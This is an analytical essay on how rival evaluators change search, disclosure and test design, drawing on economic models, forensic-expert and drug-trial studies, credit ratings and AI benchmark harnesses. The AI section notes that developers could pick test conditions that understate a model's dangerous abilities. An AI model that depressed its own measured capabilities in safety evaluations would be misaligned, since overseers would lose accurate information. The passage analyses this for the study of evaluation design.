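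Now suppose a rival will disclose any proof of danger it finds. After a weak pass, the auditor thinks the system is probably safe, so it puts the chance that the rival has such proof at only 7%. In the other 93% of cases the rival is silent, which raises the regulator's belief to about 0.37. The auditor therefore hides the weak pass, because it expects 0.341 from hiding it, slightly more than the 0.34 it would get from disclosing it. The rival hides its weak fails for the same reason.

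When both evaluators disclose only conclusive findings, the regulator's average squared error is 0.190, compared with 0.186 when the company's auditor works alone. The harm is small, and Kartik and colleagues chose the numbers to produce it, but the example proves that adding an opposed evaluator can make a decision-maker worse off, even though that evaluator brings its own evidence.

Lowering the cost of disclosure can also do harm. If the cost in this example is 0.38 instead of 0.36, there is an equilibrium in which the competitor's auditor never discloses and the company's auditor goes back to disclosing weak passes, so the error is 0.186 again. A regulator that cut the cost from 0.38 to 0.36 for both sides could therefore end up less well informed.

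Penalties and disclosure costs have opposite effects because a silent auditor is withholding a different result in each case. The rival's report tends to move the regulator toward the truth. This hurts an auditor hiding a fail, since the truth is probably worse than the regulator thinks, but helps an auditor withholding a weak pass to save money, since the truth is then probably better.

Both effects depend on the stake being linear. Kartik and colleagues show that the effects can reverse for a client that cares far more about avoiding a very low belief than about reaching a high one. Overlapping evidence also changes the result. If two opposed auditors would hold the same finding whenever both have one, each discloses less than it would alone, even if disclosure and concealment are free. When both are silent, the regulator has to consider that the competitor's auditor may be hiding news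 that favors the company, so silence harms the company less.

The paper doesn't cover how disclosure costs affect search, but the running example gives an indication. A cost of 0.1 for disclosing a favorable result reduces search by as much as a penalty of 0.1 for hiding an unfavorable one. Either one lowers search from 0.55 to 0.40 for a lone auditor and from 0.43 to 0.32 for each of two opposed auditors. The effects are equal because passes and fails are equally likely in the example. A rule that requires a lot of paperwork for each finding can therefore discourage testing even if it doesn't punish anyone.

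### Registering tests in advance

A duty to disclose findings is hard to enforce if nobody knows which tests took place. Registration solves this problem when every test is certain to produce a result. The regulator can treat a missing result as a fail, so the auditor gains nothing by hiding one, and a separate disclosure duty is unnecessary. Gentzkow and Kamenica prove a general version of this in *Disclosure of Endogenous Information* (2017). If experts publicly choose what to investigate and then see the results privately, requiring them to disclose those results never changes the set of possible outcomes.

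A register is meant to reveal an auditor's tests, but it also lets the auditor show that it ran none. An auditor with a linear stake then has no reason to run any tests, so it stops testing.

Henry (2009), in *Strategic Disclosure of Research Results: The Cost of Proving Your Honesty*, studies a biased researcher who produces a series of results and chooses which to report. When the decision-maker can't see how much research was done, the researcher does more than if the amount were visible. In equilibrium, the researcher also discloses every result, and is worse off overall.

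For example, suppose the 90% test costs 0.15 and always gives a result, and the regulator can't see how many tests the auditor ran. If the regulator expected none, the auditor could gain 0.2 on average by running one and showing only a pass. The regulator therefore expects a test and treats silence as a fail, so an auditor that ran no test would leave the regulator's belief at 0.1.

The auditor runs one test and shows the result. If the test fails, the auditor could hide the result and run another, but the second test would pass only 18% of the time. A pass would raise the regulator's belief by 0.8, so trying again is worth 0.144, less than the 0.15 price of a test. The regulator therefore sees an honest result, and its error is 0.09. The company has paid 0.15 and gains nothing on average. If a register made the number of tests visible, the company would save its 0.15 and the regulator's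 error would rise to 0.25.

Henry concludes that a duty to disclose results can reduce welfare, because the extra research done without it can be socially valuable. Henry also identifies cases in which the researcher does withhold evidence, which make a disclosure duty more attractive. In the example, cheap tests create a temptation to withhold results. If a test cost 0.10, a lone auditor that got a fail would run the test again, and the regulator could no longer take a pass at face value. The case for registration is therefore stronger when tests are cheap to repeat.

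An opposed rival reduces this temptation. If the regulator expects one test from each side, rerunning the test after a fail is worth only about 0.09 to the company's auditor, because the rival's result would probably reveal the truth. If a test costs 0.10, each auditor would then run one test and show the result, and the regulator's error would be 0.055. But the rival also lowers the harm of not testing from 0.40 to 0.24. If a test costs 0.30, a lone auditor might test, but two opposed auditors wouldn't both test.

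Registration has less effect on search if auditors can run private tests first. An auditor that has privately seen a pass expects a second test to pass 82% of the time. If the regulator took registration at face value, the auditor would expect a registered test to raise the regulator's belief to 0.76 on average. This gives the auditor a reason to run private tests and register only after a pass. A regulator that suspects this will be wary of auditors that register nothing, even though registration was supposed to remove that suspicion.

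### Revealing how much the auditor searched

With a linear stake, requiring auditors to reveal how much they searched also removes their motive to search, even if they can still hide their results. They don't need to search to avoid suspicion, because they can show that they haven't looked.

A threshold changes this because the company then cares about whether the regulator's belief reaches the threshold, rather than about its average. In the earlier yes-or-no example, the regulator's belief starts at 0.4 and approval requires 0.5, so the regulator approves only after a pass. An auditor that searches at x has a 0.42x chance of getting a pass, so with a cost of x²/4, a lone auditor would search at 0.84.

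The auditor would search at this level whether or not the regulator could see how much it searched, and whether or not the auditor had to disclose fails. The regulator refuses both when the auditor reports a fail and when it reports nothing, so the auditor loses nothing by revealing its fails or how much it searched. For the same reason, neither disclosure duty improves the regulator's decision.

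Which side does the testing depends on what the regulator would do without evidence. If the regulator initially thought the system had a 0.6 probability of being safe, it would approve by default. The company's auditor would then have no reason to search, and a competitor's auditor working alone would search for a failing result at 0.84.

A duty to disclose findings can still affect a rival's search when the decision depends on a threshold. Suppose again that the regulator's belief starts at 0.4 and the two auditors search at the same time. With no duty, the company's auditor searches at about 0.81 and the competitor's auditor at about 0.15, looking for a fail that would cancel a pass. If both must disclose everything, the company's auditor searches at about 0.83 and the competitor's at only about 0.01. The competitor's auditor searches less because it might find a pass when the company's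 auditor has found nothing, and disclosing that pass would win approval for the company.

The regulator makes the wrong decision about 15% of the time in both cases, so losing the competitor's search does little harm. The competitor's auditor could avoid the risk by waiting for the company's auditor to report a pass before running its own test. A regulator that imposes a duty to disclose findings can therefore encourage the other side to respond by letting the side with the burden of proof report first.

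In the table below, "proved" means that a result holds throughout its model, "computed" means that it comes from the examples above, and "unknown" means that neither the models nor the examples settle the question.

| Duty or cost | Setting | Search per evaluator | Disclosure | Net effect on the decision-maker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty for hiding | One evaluator, linear stake | Falls (proved) | No increase in the share disclosed if search cost is quadratic (proved) | No better informed if search cost is quadratic (proved) |
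| Penalty for hiding | Two opposed, linear stake | Falls (proved) | Unknown in general | Worse informed in the running example (computed), unknown in general |
| Penalty for hiding | Two evaluators, search fixed, linear stake | Fixed by assumption | At least as much as alone (proved) | Better off than with one evaluator (proved) |
| Cost of disclosing | Two evaluators, search fixed, linear stake | Fixed by assumption | No more than alone (proved) | Can be worse off than with one evaluator (proved) |
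| Cost of disclosing | One or two opposed, linear stake | Falls in the running example (computed) | Unknown in general | Unknown in general |
| Disclose every finding | One or two opposed, linear stake | None (proved) | Nothing to disclose | Learns nothing (proved) |
| Disclose every finding | One evaluator, threshold | Stays at 0.84 (computed) | Every result | Same decision (computed) |
| Disclose every finding | Two opposed, threshold | Company's auditor from 0.81 to 0.83, competitor's from 0.15 to 0.01 (computed) | Every result | Wrong about 15% of the time either way (computed) |
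| Register tests | One or two opposed, linear stake, no private tests | None (proved) | Nothing to disclose | Learns nothing (proved) |
| Register tests | Private tests possible | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Reveal amount of search | One or two opposed, linear stake | None (proved) | Nothing to disclose | Learns nothing (proved) |
| Reveal amount of search | One evaluator, threshold | Stays at 0.84 (computed) | Passes, with fails optional | Same decision (computed) |

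## How opposition affects the quality of each test

So far, every auditor in the running example has had the same 90% accurate test and has chosen only how hard to search and what to disclose. Real auditors also choose the test. If two opposed auditors each picked a test that was bound to favor their own client, the regulator would learn little, even if both searched hard and disclosed everything.

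A good test has four properties. It could have come out either way, so its result can change somebody's mind. It covers the cases that matter for the decision. Its scoring doesn't depend on who is paying. Finally, another evaluator who follows the same procedure will get roughly the same result.

### Slanting a test without lying

An auditor can weaken any of these properties without saying anything false, for example by choosing a test whose result is predictable. To show that a system is safer than the alternatives, the company's auditor can compare it with one that everybody knows is worse. The auditor can also set the pass mark so low that almost any system would pass.

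Coverage depends on the sample and on how hard the auditor tries to bring out the system's full ability. A system might do something dangerous only when it has good instructions, the right tools and several attempts. An auditor that asks once and provides no tools can truthfully report that the system didn't do it. The competitor's auditor might instead spend weeks producing a failure that no ordinary user would see.

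Scoring involves judgement whenever an answer is borderline, and an auditor may settle the doubtful cases in its client's favor without noticing.

The choice of when to stop testing affects whether a result is reproducible. Suppose two systems are equally good, and each round of testing is equally likely to favor either one. An auditor that plans up to nine rounds but stops as soon as its client's system is ahead can report a lead 75% of the time, while an evaluator that always runs all nine rounds would find that system ahead only half the time.

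### Which test a biased seller chooses

*Test Design and Minimum Standards* (DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz, 2019) models a seller that privately chooses a test and then decides whether to disclose the result. Buyers learn which test the seller chose only if it discloses the result. Every test sometimes gives no result, so a seller that discloses nothing may not have a result to disclose.

Grossman's apple seller can illustrate the model. Suppose the seller has a box that is equally likely to hold any number of apples from 0 to 100. The seller can't count them, but can choose a pass mark and have the box checked for at least that many apples. The check gives a result half the time, and the seller shows a pass and hides a fail.

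If buyers expect a pass mark of 62, they value a passing box at 81 apples and an unlabelled box at about 43. The seller can do better by secretly lowering the mark to 41. A pass is then worth only 71, but boxes with 41 to 62 apples now pass too, instead of selling for 43. The seller gains about 0.9 apples on average. Its best pass mark is always the value of an unlabelled box, because any box with more apples than that is worth passing. Buyers expect this, so the pass mark and the value of an unlabelled box both settle at about 41.

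DeMarzo and colleagues call the general rule the minimum principle. The seller chooses the test that would lead buyers to offer the lowest price when it stays silent, if they knew which test it had chosen. If buyers expected any other test, the seller could secretly switch to this one and still get the higher price whenever it stayed silent.

Under this rule, the seller prefers tests that are more accurate and more likely to give a result, but sets the pass mark too low, at 41. Buyers would learn most from a mark of 62, which would fail the boxes that only just pass now. The problem gets worse as tests become more reliable. If the check gave a result 90% of the time, the seller would set the mark at 24.

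The model doesn't include a rival, but the apple example can be extended to add one. Suppose a competitor wants buyers to value the box less and can have it checked separately, again with a 50% chance of a result. The competitor shows only results that put the number of apples below its own mark. The seller's pass mark falls slightly, from 41 to 38. If the seller stays silent about a box with about 38 apples, buyers will value it at 50 if the competitor is also silent and at 26 if the competitor has a result to show, for an average of 38.

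| Who tests, and who sets the marks | Seller's pass mark | Competitor's mark | Buyers' average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody tests | – | – | 833 |
| Seller alone, choosing its own mark | 41 | – | 656 |
| Seller alone, with the most informative mark | 62 | – | 608 |
| Seller and competitor, choosing their own marks | 38 | 62 | 555 |
| Seller and competitor, with the most informative marks | 67 | 33 | 463 |

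Adding the competitor makes the seller's test slightly easier to pass, but buyers still gain because they have a second source of results. Requiring both sides to use tougher standards would help buyers almost as much as adding the competitor did. The chance of getting a result is fixed in this example, so neither side can respond to the other by searching less.

DeMarzo and colleagues recommend that regulators set minimum standards for this reason. They also find that a seller that fears a low valuation more than it values a high one will choose an even easier test. A seller with private good news may choose a harder test to set itself apart, so the choice of test can itself be informative.

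The regulator might instead require the seller to reveal which test it chose, so that the seller couldn't secretly switch tests. But as with registration, a seller with a linear stake would then have no reason to pay for any test.

In *Evidence Acquisition and Voluntary Disclosure*, Shishkin (2022) studies a case where the stake isn't linear, because the decision-maker's threshold for saying yes is most likely to be near one particular level. Testing is free. When results are unreliable, the biased party chooses a simple pass/fail test whether or not the decision-maker can see its choice. As reliability improves, the pass mark rises if the choice is visible and falls if it is hidden, but the hidden mark stays higher. Making the choice of test visible can therefore lead to an easier test, so a regulator that wants a demanding test may have to specify it.

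### Experts reading the same files

Court records contain many cases of experts agreeing with whoever hired them, but lawyers may be hiring experts who already agree with them. *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* points out that studies of real cases can't explain the pattern because they aren't true experiments.

Murrie and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, ran an experiment in which clients didn't choose their experts. They paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders, and deceived some into believing they were working for the prosecution and others for the defense. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime*, the offenders' files came from four real cases. The experts scored each offender on two widely used risk-assessment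 instruments.

Experts who thought they were working for the prosecution tended to give higher risk scores than those who thought they were working for the defense. The largest difference was 0.85 standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert 73% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no bias. The bias was much larger on the more subjective of the two instruments, which suggests that detailed scoring rules leave less room for it.

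This could have happened without the experts intending it. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* describes how an expert can come to feel part of the client's team and overlook evidence that contradicts the client's position.

This is strong evidence that a client can affect scoring, because all the experts had the same files and instruments. Each expert believed they were working for one side, but the experiment doesn't show what an opponent would add, because the researchers didn't compare experts who expected an opposing report with experts who didn't. An expert who expects cross-examination might score more carefully, or might favor their own side more to offset the other side.

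### Rival drug companies' trials

Drug companies control much more of the test than these experts did. In *Why Olanzapine Beats Risperidone, Risperidone Beats Quetiapine, and Quetiapine Beats Olanzapine*, Heres and colleagues (2006) examined the abstracts of 30 company-funded trials that compared newer antipsychotic drugs directly with one another. They masked the drugs' names and doses and asked two physicians which drug each abstract favored. Twenty-seven of the 30 favored the sponsor's drug. Trials of the same two drugs reached opposite conclusions depending on who paid. California Healthline's *Company-Funded Drug Trials Favor Company’s Treatments* reports that all five of Eli Lilly's trials against risperidone favored its own drug, olanzapine, while three of the four funded by Janssen, which makes risperidone, favored risperidone.

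Heres and colleagues then read the full reports to see how this might have happened. Risperidone's manufacturer used doses of 2 to 6 mg a day in some of its own trials. Some other trials allowed up to 12 mg, although research from the mid-1990s had found that doses above 8 mg caused more side effects without working any better. Trials of olanzapine often limited the dose to 15 mg a day, which excluded its most effective dose of 20 mg.

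Other choices affected who was in the trial and what counted as success. Few reports said whether the trial had excluded patients who had already failed to respond to the older drug. Including them would put that drug at a disadvantage. In two trials, a drug could count as equivalent to its rival if it achieved just over 60% of the rival's effect. One long trial kept only the patients who had responded in the first few weeks, then measured their further improvement. Heres and colleagues also question whether it is worth testing for weight gain when the sponsor's drug is known to have little effect on weight and its rival is known to increase it.

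The reviewers who looked for these problems knew who had sponsored each trial, and they acknowledged that there was no proof that the problems changed the results. They considered most of the biases subtle rather than deliberate, and thought that the industry's trials were often better run than independent ones. Among other remedies, they suggested that a company planning a trial could ask its competitor to recommend the dose for the competitor's own drug.

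The count of 27 in 30 could reflect biased testing, a tendency to publish only favorable results, or both. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) goes further toward separating these explanations, using 509 published trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics and 77 unpublished ones. It compares trials that tested exactly the same pair of drugs but had different sponsors. For example, Wyeth funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against Eli Lilly's Prozac, and Effexor did better in 12 of them. In three trials of the same two drugs with other funding, Effexor did better only once.

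Across all published trials, a drug's advantage over the others in its trial was 0.17 standard deviations larger when its own manufacturer was involved. The average advantage was 0.35, so sponsorship made a drug look about 49% more effective. This figure excludes any benefit from choosing a weak comparison, because it comes from comparing trials that tested the same drugs against each other. Oostrom finds that companies also tend to test their drugs against less effective ones.

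The effect was 0.25 standard deviations, or 83%, when all the trials being compared had industry funding, and 0.16, or 39%, when the comparison included trials with no commercial sponsor. Oostrom attributes the difference to opposed incentives. If Wyeth's trials favor Effexor and Lilly's favor Prozac, the gap between them includes both slants. But 0.25 is less than twice 0.16, so these figures don't suggest that each company slants its trials more because it has a rival. This is only a rough check, because the two estimates come from different sets of drugs.

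Oostrom finds little evidence that trial design explains the effect. Features such as dosage, trial length and patients' age account for about 4% of it, with a margin of error from −38% to 45%. Unpublished results seem to matter much more. Of 163 antidepressant trials that researchers registered between 2006 and 2010, only 23% had results in Oostrom's data. If the data contain only a quarter of the trials that took place, and the missing ones resemble the unpublished trials Oostrom could find, publication bias accounts for about 90% of the effect. If only the unpublished trials are undercounted in this way, it accounts for about half.

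This seems to conflict with Heres and colleagues' emphasis on doses and patients, but most of Oostrom's trials are of antidepressants, and the antipsychotic results alone are too imprecise to show any effect. Oostrom also can't measure everything a sponsor controls, such as how closely doctors monitored patients. On present evidence, hiding results is probably the larger problem for antidepressants, and the question is still open for antipsychotics.

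If hidden results are the main cause of the sponsorship effect, registering trials in advance should reduce it. In 2005, leading medical journals began to require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients if they wanted to publish it. The sponsorship effect was significantly smaller afterwards. It was also smaller in registered trials than in unregistered ones, though the statistical evidence for this is weaker. Disclosure laws and professional norms were changing at the same time, so registration may not explain the whole decline. These estimates also measure only what trials reported, so they can't be used to determine whether registration deterred companies from running some trials.

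### Two measurements of the same AI model

In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest flagship model, on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores, 62.7% and 99.9%. They differ because of the harness, the software that connects a model to a test and controls what the model can remember. With the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's model, Astra keeps only what it writes down. The Provider Adapter harness uses OpenAI-designed features to preserve Astra's private reasoning between moves and condense long histories.

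The gap between the two scores shows how much an interested party could gain by choosing the test conditions. It isn't evidence of a biased evaluator, because ARC Prize ran both tests and published both scores. The harness mattered more than how much the model reasoned. With the Provider Adapter, Astra scored 96.7% even with its reasoning setting at "none".

The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many accounts of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with 7.8% for an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The 7.8% came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with 62.7%. The 99.9% and 7.8% were both accurate, but comparing them exaggerated the improvement.

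OpenAI had already objected to the Standard harness. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, July 2026) explained that the harness discarded the model's reasoning after every move. When OpenAI kept that reasoning and condensed long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI stood to benefit from this conclusion, but it had also found a real limit on what the test measured. It would have had much less reason to look for one if Sol had scored well.

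A company that wants to advertise its model will look for test conditions that bring out the model's full ability. When the same company needs to show that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it benefits from conditions that lower the model's performance, such as a harness that doesn't give the model access to its earlier work.

The other measurement uses Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of programming tasks that a model carries out by typing commands. Vellum, a software company, lists a score of 57.7% for Astra in its review of OpenAI's launch figures. Artificial Analysis (2026), a firm that tests models from many companies, obtained 56% in its own run. According to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*, the benchmark has 66 tasks, so each is worth about 1.5 percentage points. The 1.7-point gap between the two scores is about one task and could easily be due to chance.

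This agreement is mildly reassuring about the scoring, but Artificial Analysis ran Astra in Codex, OpenAI's programming software. An outside evaluator that adopts the developer's conditions can confirm the developer's score without testing whether those conditions favor the developer's model. On Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard for an earlier version of the benchmark, GPT-5.5 scores 83.4% in Codex and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scores 83.1% in Anthropic's software. When both use Terminal-Bench's software, GPT-5.5 falls to 78.2% and Fable 5 to 80.4%, which reverses their order. The margins of error are about two points, so neither lead is certain.

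Rival companies also publish scores for each other's models. R&D World's *Terminal-Bench 2.1 model scores* (2026) lists scores from both OpenAI and Anthropic for three Claude models, and Anthropic's are higher by 0.9 to 3.8 points. This looks like the allegiance that Murrie and colleagues found, but the companies may have used different harnesses. OpenAI's score for Claude Opus 4.8, 78.9%, also matches Terminal-Bench's public leaderboard, so OpenAI may have copied it from there. To detect bias in the scoring, the two companies would have to test the same model with the same harness.

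### Whether opposite slants cancel

A decision-maker that knows how a test is slanted can correct the systematic error without an opposed test, but can't recover the information that a better test would have provided. The apple buyers know that the seller set a pass mark of 41, so they value a box that passes at 71 apples, which is right on average. But they still can't tell a box with 45 apples from one with 95.

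It is also unclear how well people make this correction. Oostrom cites some evidence that doctors discount company-funded trials, but studies of how prescriptions respond to trial results haven't taken funding into account. Oostrom roughly estimates that proper discounting would reduce approvals of psychiatric drugs by 10% and prescriptions by 8% to 18%.

If the decision-maker doesn't know how large the slants are, averaging two opposed tests removes them only if they are equally large. The average must also give equal weight to each side, not to each test. In Oostrom's example, Effexor did better than Prozac in 13 of 17 trials (76%), but Wyeth paid for 14 of the 17. Giving Wyeth's trials and the others equal weight as groups reduces the figure to 60%. That estimate is very uncertain because one group has only three trials.

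Averaging can't remove a bias that both sides share. Two rival drug companies disagree about whose drug is better, but both want doctors to believe that drugs of this kind work. In Oostrom's data, company sponsorship raises the measured benefit of the sponsor's drug by 0.26 standard deviations but raises its advantage over the other treatments by 0.17, because the weakest treatment in the trial also does better. Averaging trials by both companies could therefore give a fair comparison of the two drugs but still exaggerate how well both work.

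Pass/fail results are even easier to misread. Suppose the company's auditor uses a lenient test that 99% of safe systems and 90% of unsafe ones pass, while the competitor's auditor uses a harsh test that 90% of safe systems and 99% of unsafe ones fail. The regulator starts with a belief of 0.8 that the system is safe and receives a pass from the company's auditor and a fail from the competitor's. This pair of results is equally likely for a safe system and an unsafe one, so the regulator's belief should stay at 0.8. If the regulator instead counts the results as one vote for each side, it might lower its belief to 0.5. Each test is informative mainly when its result goes against the client who paid for it, and the client would prefer to hide that result.

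Averaging also makes little sense when two tests measure different things. The average of Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores is about 81%, which isn't close to any score that ARC Prize recorded under either harness. The Standard score is more useful for comparing Astra with other companies' models, and the Provider Adapter score for judging what Astra can do with OpenAI's features switched on. ARC Prize now plans to publish both and label the conditions. A regulator with two opposed auditors could have each one test the system under the other's conditions, which would show how much of their disagreement comes from the choice of test.

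## What has been observed about effort under opposition

In the running example, an auditor's search effort is about 0.55 when it works alone and about 0.43 when an opposed auditor also reports. Predictions like this are difficult to check against real behavior because outsiders rarely see how hard an evaluator looked. Experimenters can measure effort by selling evidence and counting what people buy. Field studies usually have to infer effort from an evaluator's fees or from the quality of its finished reports.

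### How much evidence each side buys

In *Discovery and Presentation of Evidence in Adversary and Nonadversary Proceedings*, Lind, Thibaut and Walker (1973) had 104 first-year law students act as attorneys in an invented criminal case about self-defense. Each student had five chances to buy facts about the case with points they believed were worth money. Each fact cost more than the last. The students then chose which facts to pass on to the judge.

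Half of the students were partisans, who represented one party and stood to earn more if that party won. The other half were neutral. They had to help the judge reach a fair and accurate decision, and the verdict didn't affect their pay. Lind and colleagues told each student whether the other attorney was partisan or neutral, and controlled what share of each student's facts favored that student's side. The table gives the average number of facts each student bought.

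| Attorney | Other attorney | 25% of facts favorable | 50% favorable | 75% favorable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Neutral | 19.0 | 21.6 | 23.5 |
| Neutral | Partisan | 21.5 | 23.6 | 22.5 |
| Partisan | Neutral | 24.5 | 22.4 | 19.5 |
| Partisan | Partisan | 27.5 | 19.6 | 17.0 |

Partisan attorneys searched significantly harder than neutral ones only when most of the evidence was against them. In those cases they bought 26 facts on average, compared with about 20 for neutral attorneys. When the evidence was balanced or favorable, the two groups didn't differ significantly. This contradicts a standard defense of adversarial trials, that partisan lawyers investigate more thoroughly. But it fits the models of yes-or-no decisions, since a side that is already winning has little to gain from more evidence. In Gul and Pesendorfer's contest between political parties, only the party that is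 behind provides information.

The bottom two rows compare partisans who faced an opposed attorney with those who faced a neutral one. Those facing an opposed attorney bought about 12% more facts when the evidence was against them and about 13% fewer in the other two cases. Lind and colleagues don't report any of these differences as significant. With eight to ten students in each cell, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

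Even a clear difference wouldn't have tested the main prediction, because every student believed there was another attorney. The running example predicts more search against an opposed rival than against a neutral one, because a neutral rival shows every result it finds and so corrects more of the regulator's mistakes. If the rival searches at 0.43, the company's auditor searches at about 0.35 when the rival is neutral and at 0.43 when it is opposed. The students' purchases moved in that direction only when the evidence was against them. But the students saw each batch of facts before deciding whether to buy more, whereas the auditors in the example choose their search level once.

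### What reaches the decision-maker

The attorney with the weaker case searched harder, so the judge received a distorted mix of evidence. When two partisan attorneys opposed each other and 25% of the available facts favored one side, about 36% of the facts they presented favored that side. The difference in how many facts each attorney bought explains almost all of this gap. The attorney with the weaker case bought 27.5 facts on average, about 7 of them favorable, while the opponent bought 17, about 13 of them favorable to the opponent. If each attorney presented only favorable facts, 35% of the total would support the weaker case. If both had bought the same number, the figure would have been 25%.

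Pairs of neutral attorneys presented evidence in roughly the proportions they found it. Lind and colleagues suggest that the partisans' distortion may be useful because it protects a party when the first facts found are unrepresentative. But if those facts are representative, the distortion makes the stronger case look weaker than it is.

Opposed partisans didn't give the judge more facts than neutral attorneys did. Pairs of partisans presented between 18 and 19 different facts on average, and pairs of neutral attorneys presented just under 20, a difference that could be due to chance.

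Partisans became slightly more open when the other attorney was also partisan. Their average slant fell from about 0.95 to 0.85 on an index where 0 means passing on facts in the proportions found and 1 means the greatest possible slant. Kartik and colleagues' work on disclosure predicts a shift in this direction when concealment carries a penalty, but the students faced no explicit penalty. Lind and colleagues suggest instead that students facing an opponent were so eager to win that they mistook some unfavorable facts for favorable ones. Students who overestimated how much of the evidence favored their side did tend to pass on more unfavorable facts.

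Wu and Ye's *Competition in Persuasion: An Experiment* (2021) tested the optimistic models of competition, in which tests are free and everyone can see which test an evaluator chose. In 14 sessions with 197 undergraduates at the University of Arizona, a computer drew a ball from a box of three red balls and seven blue ones, and a decision-maker earned money for guessing its color correctly. In half the sessions, each decision-maker heard from one evaluator, who earned money only if the guess was red. The evaluator could choose a perfect detector, a slanted one that reported a fifth of blue balls as red, or no detector.

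In the other sessions, a second evaluator earned money only if the guess was blue. This evaluator saw the first one's detector and result, then chose from a similar set of detectors slanted toward blue.

Wu and Ye measured information by how often a decision-maker who interpreted the results correctly would guess right. Without any results, the decision-maker would guess right 70% of the time.

| | One evaluator | Two opposed evaluators |
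|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 86% | 100% |
| Observed | 87.9% | 95.6% |

Adding a second evaluator closed about two-thirds of the gap between what one evaluator revealed and full information. Most of that improvement (73%) came from the second evaluator's own results, and the other 27% came from the first evaluator revealing more. The share of first evaluators' choices that went to the slanted detector fell from 66% to 48%, but some first evaluators switched to using no detector at all.

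Choosing no detector was never in a first evaluator's interest, so some participants who did so may not have understood the game. When Wu and Ye excluded participants who often chose no detector, each evaluator accounted for half of the improvement. The exclusion depends on the choices the experiment was measuring, so the result is a useful check but not necessarily a better estimate.

In theory, a first evaluator should have chosen the perfect detector, because a rival could exploit a slanted one. But second evaluators chose the best reply to a slanted "red" result only 56% of the time, and decision-makers guessed wrong almost a quarter of the time when the two slanted detectors disagreed. As a result, first evaluators earned about as much from the slanted detector as from the perfect one.

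The experiment supports the claim that competition increases information when tests are free. It doesn't show what happens to effort, because the detectors cost nothing. It also had no sessions with two evaluators on the same side, so its results can't separate the benefit of opposition from the benefit of a second source. Extra sources don't always help. Wu and Ye describe an earlier experiment by Battaglini and others in which consulting several committees with different preferences didn't give a legislature significantly more information than consulting one.

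### How decision-makers treat silence

In the running example, a rival reduces an auditor's search only because the regulator is suspicious of silence. If the regulator ignored silence, missing a pass would leave its belief 0.4 lower than finding it would, whether or not the rival had found a fail. The auditor would then search at 0.40 with or without a rival. The size of the predicted effect therefore depends on how suspicious real decision-makers are.

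In an experiment published in 2000, Michael Block and colleagues compared an adversarial procedure, in which two parties controlled the evidence and a referee only decided, with an inquisitorial one, in which the referee led the investigation. The party that deserved to lose knew a discrediting fact that its opponent had reason to expose. The inquisitorial procedure revealed more and led to more accurate decisions when the opponent knew nothing about the fact, but the adversarial procedure did better when the opponent had a clue about it.

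Block and Parker (2000), in *Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making*, looked at cases in which the decisive fact stayed hidden. Decision-makers didn't draw the inferences that Shin's model assumes, and under the adversarial procedure they were more inclined to divide the disputed amount equally. Equal division can be sensible if both sides are equally likely to be hiding something, as in the running example, where the silences of two equally matched auditors cancel out. It makes less sense when one side is known to be better informed, because that side's silence should count against it.

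Other experiments also suggest that people are too trusting of silence. According to Wu and Ye, unravelling is incomplete in the laboratory because decision-makers are fairly optimistic about whatever an evaluator doesn't disclose. In one experiment they describe (Sheth 2019), competition led evaluators to disclose more but did little to change what decision-makers inferred from silence. If regulators and courts behave the same way, a rival should reduce search by less than the example predicts.

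### Watchers in financial markets

Companies pay the rating agency S&P to rate them, whereas investors pay Egan-Jones, a smaller agency. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality*, compared S&P's ratings of the same companies before and after Egan-Jones began to cover them. The sample included 588 companies and about 12,000 observations from 1999 to 2011, according to the CFA Institute's summary of the paper (2014).

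Xia compared S&P's ratings with a separate estimate of how likely each company was to default. After Egan-Jones arrived, the ratings became three times more responsive to default risk. Investors also reacted more strongly to S&P's downgrades over the three days around each announcement, though not significantly more to its upgrades. Ratings had got worse when Fitch arrived, but Fitch, unlike Egan-Jones, was competing for S&P's clients.

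A before-and-after comparison can't prove that Egan-Jones caused S&P's ratings to improve, because Egan-Jones didn't choose at random which companies to cover or when to start. If it started when investors were becoming worried about a company, S&P might have been watching that company more closely anyway. S&P may also have received better information without doing any more work. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure* finds that managers voluntarily disclosed more bad news once Egan-Jones covered their company.

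S&P might simply have copied its rival. Xia argues against this because S&P seems to have responded only when Egan-Jones gave a company a lower rating than S&P had. But an agency might choose to copy only low ratings, since missing bad news does more harm to its reputation than missing good news.

Egan-Jones isn't a purely opposed evaluator either, because investors pay for its ratings, and some investors gain when a company does well while others have bet against it. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (2018) reports at least three instances in which the agency's founder learned which kind of bet a client had made. Egan-Jones also isn't necessarily the better judge of credit risk. *Are investor-paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) finds that S&P's ratings are more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's are about as accurate as Egan-Jones's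 or less so. If Egan-Jones did improve S&P's ratings, it did so without being more accurate than S&P.

Even if the effect is real, it shows that the ratings became more informative, not that more effort went into them. S&P may already have known about a company's problems and stopped softening its ratings once another agency might expose those problems. Kartik and colleagues predict this kind of change when concealment carries a penalty, even if evaluators search no harder.

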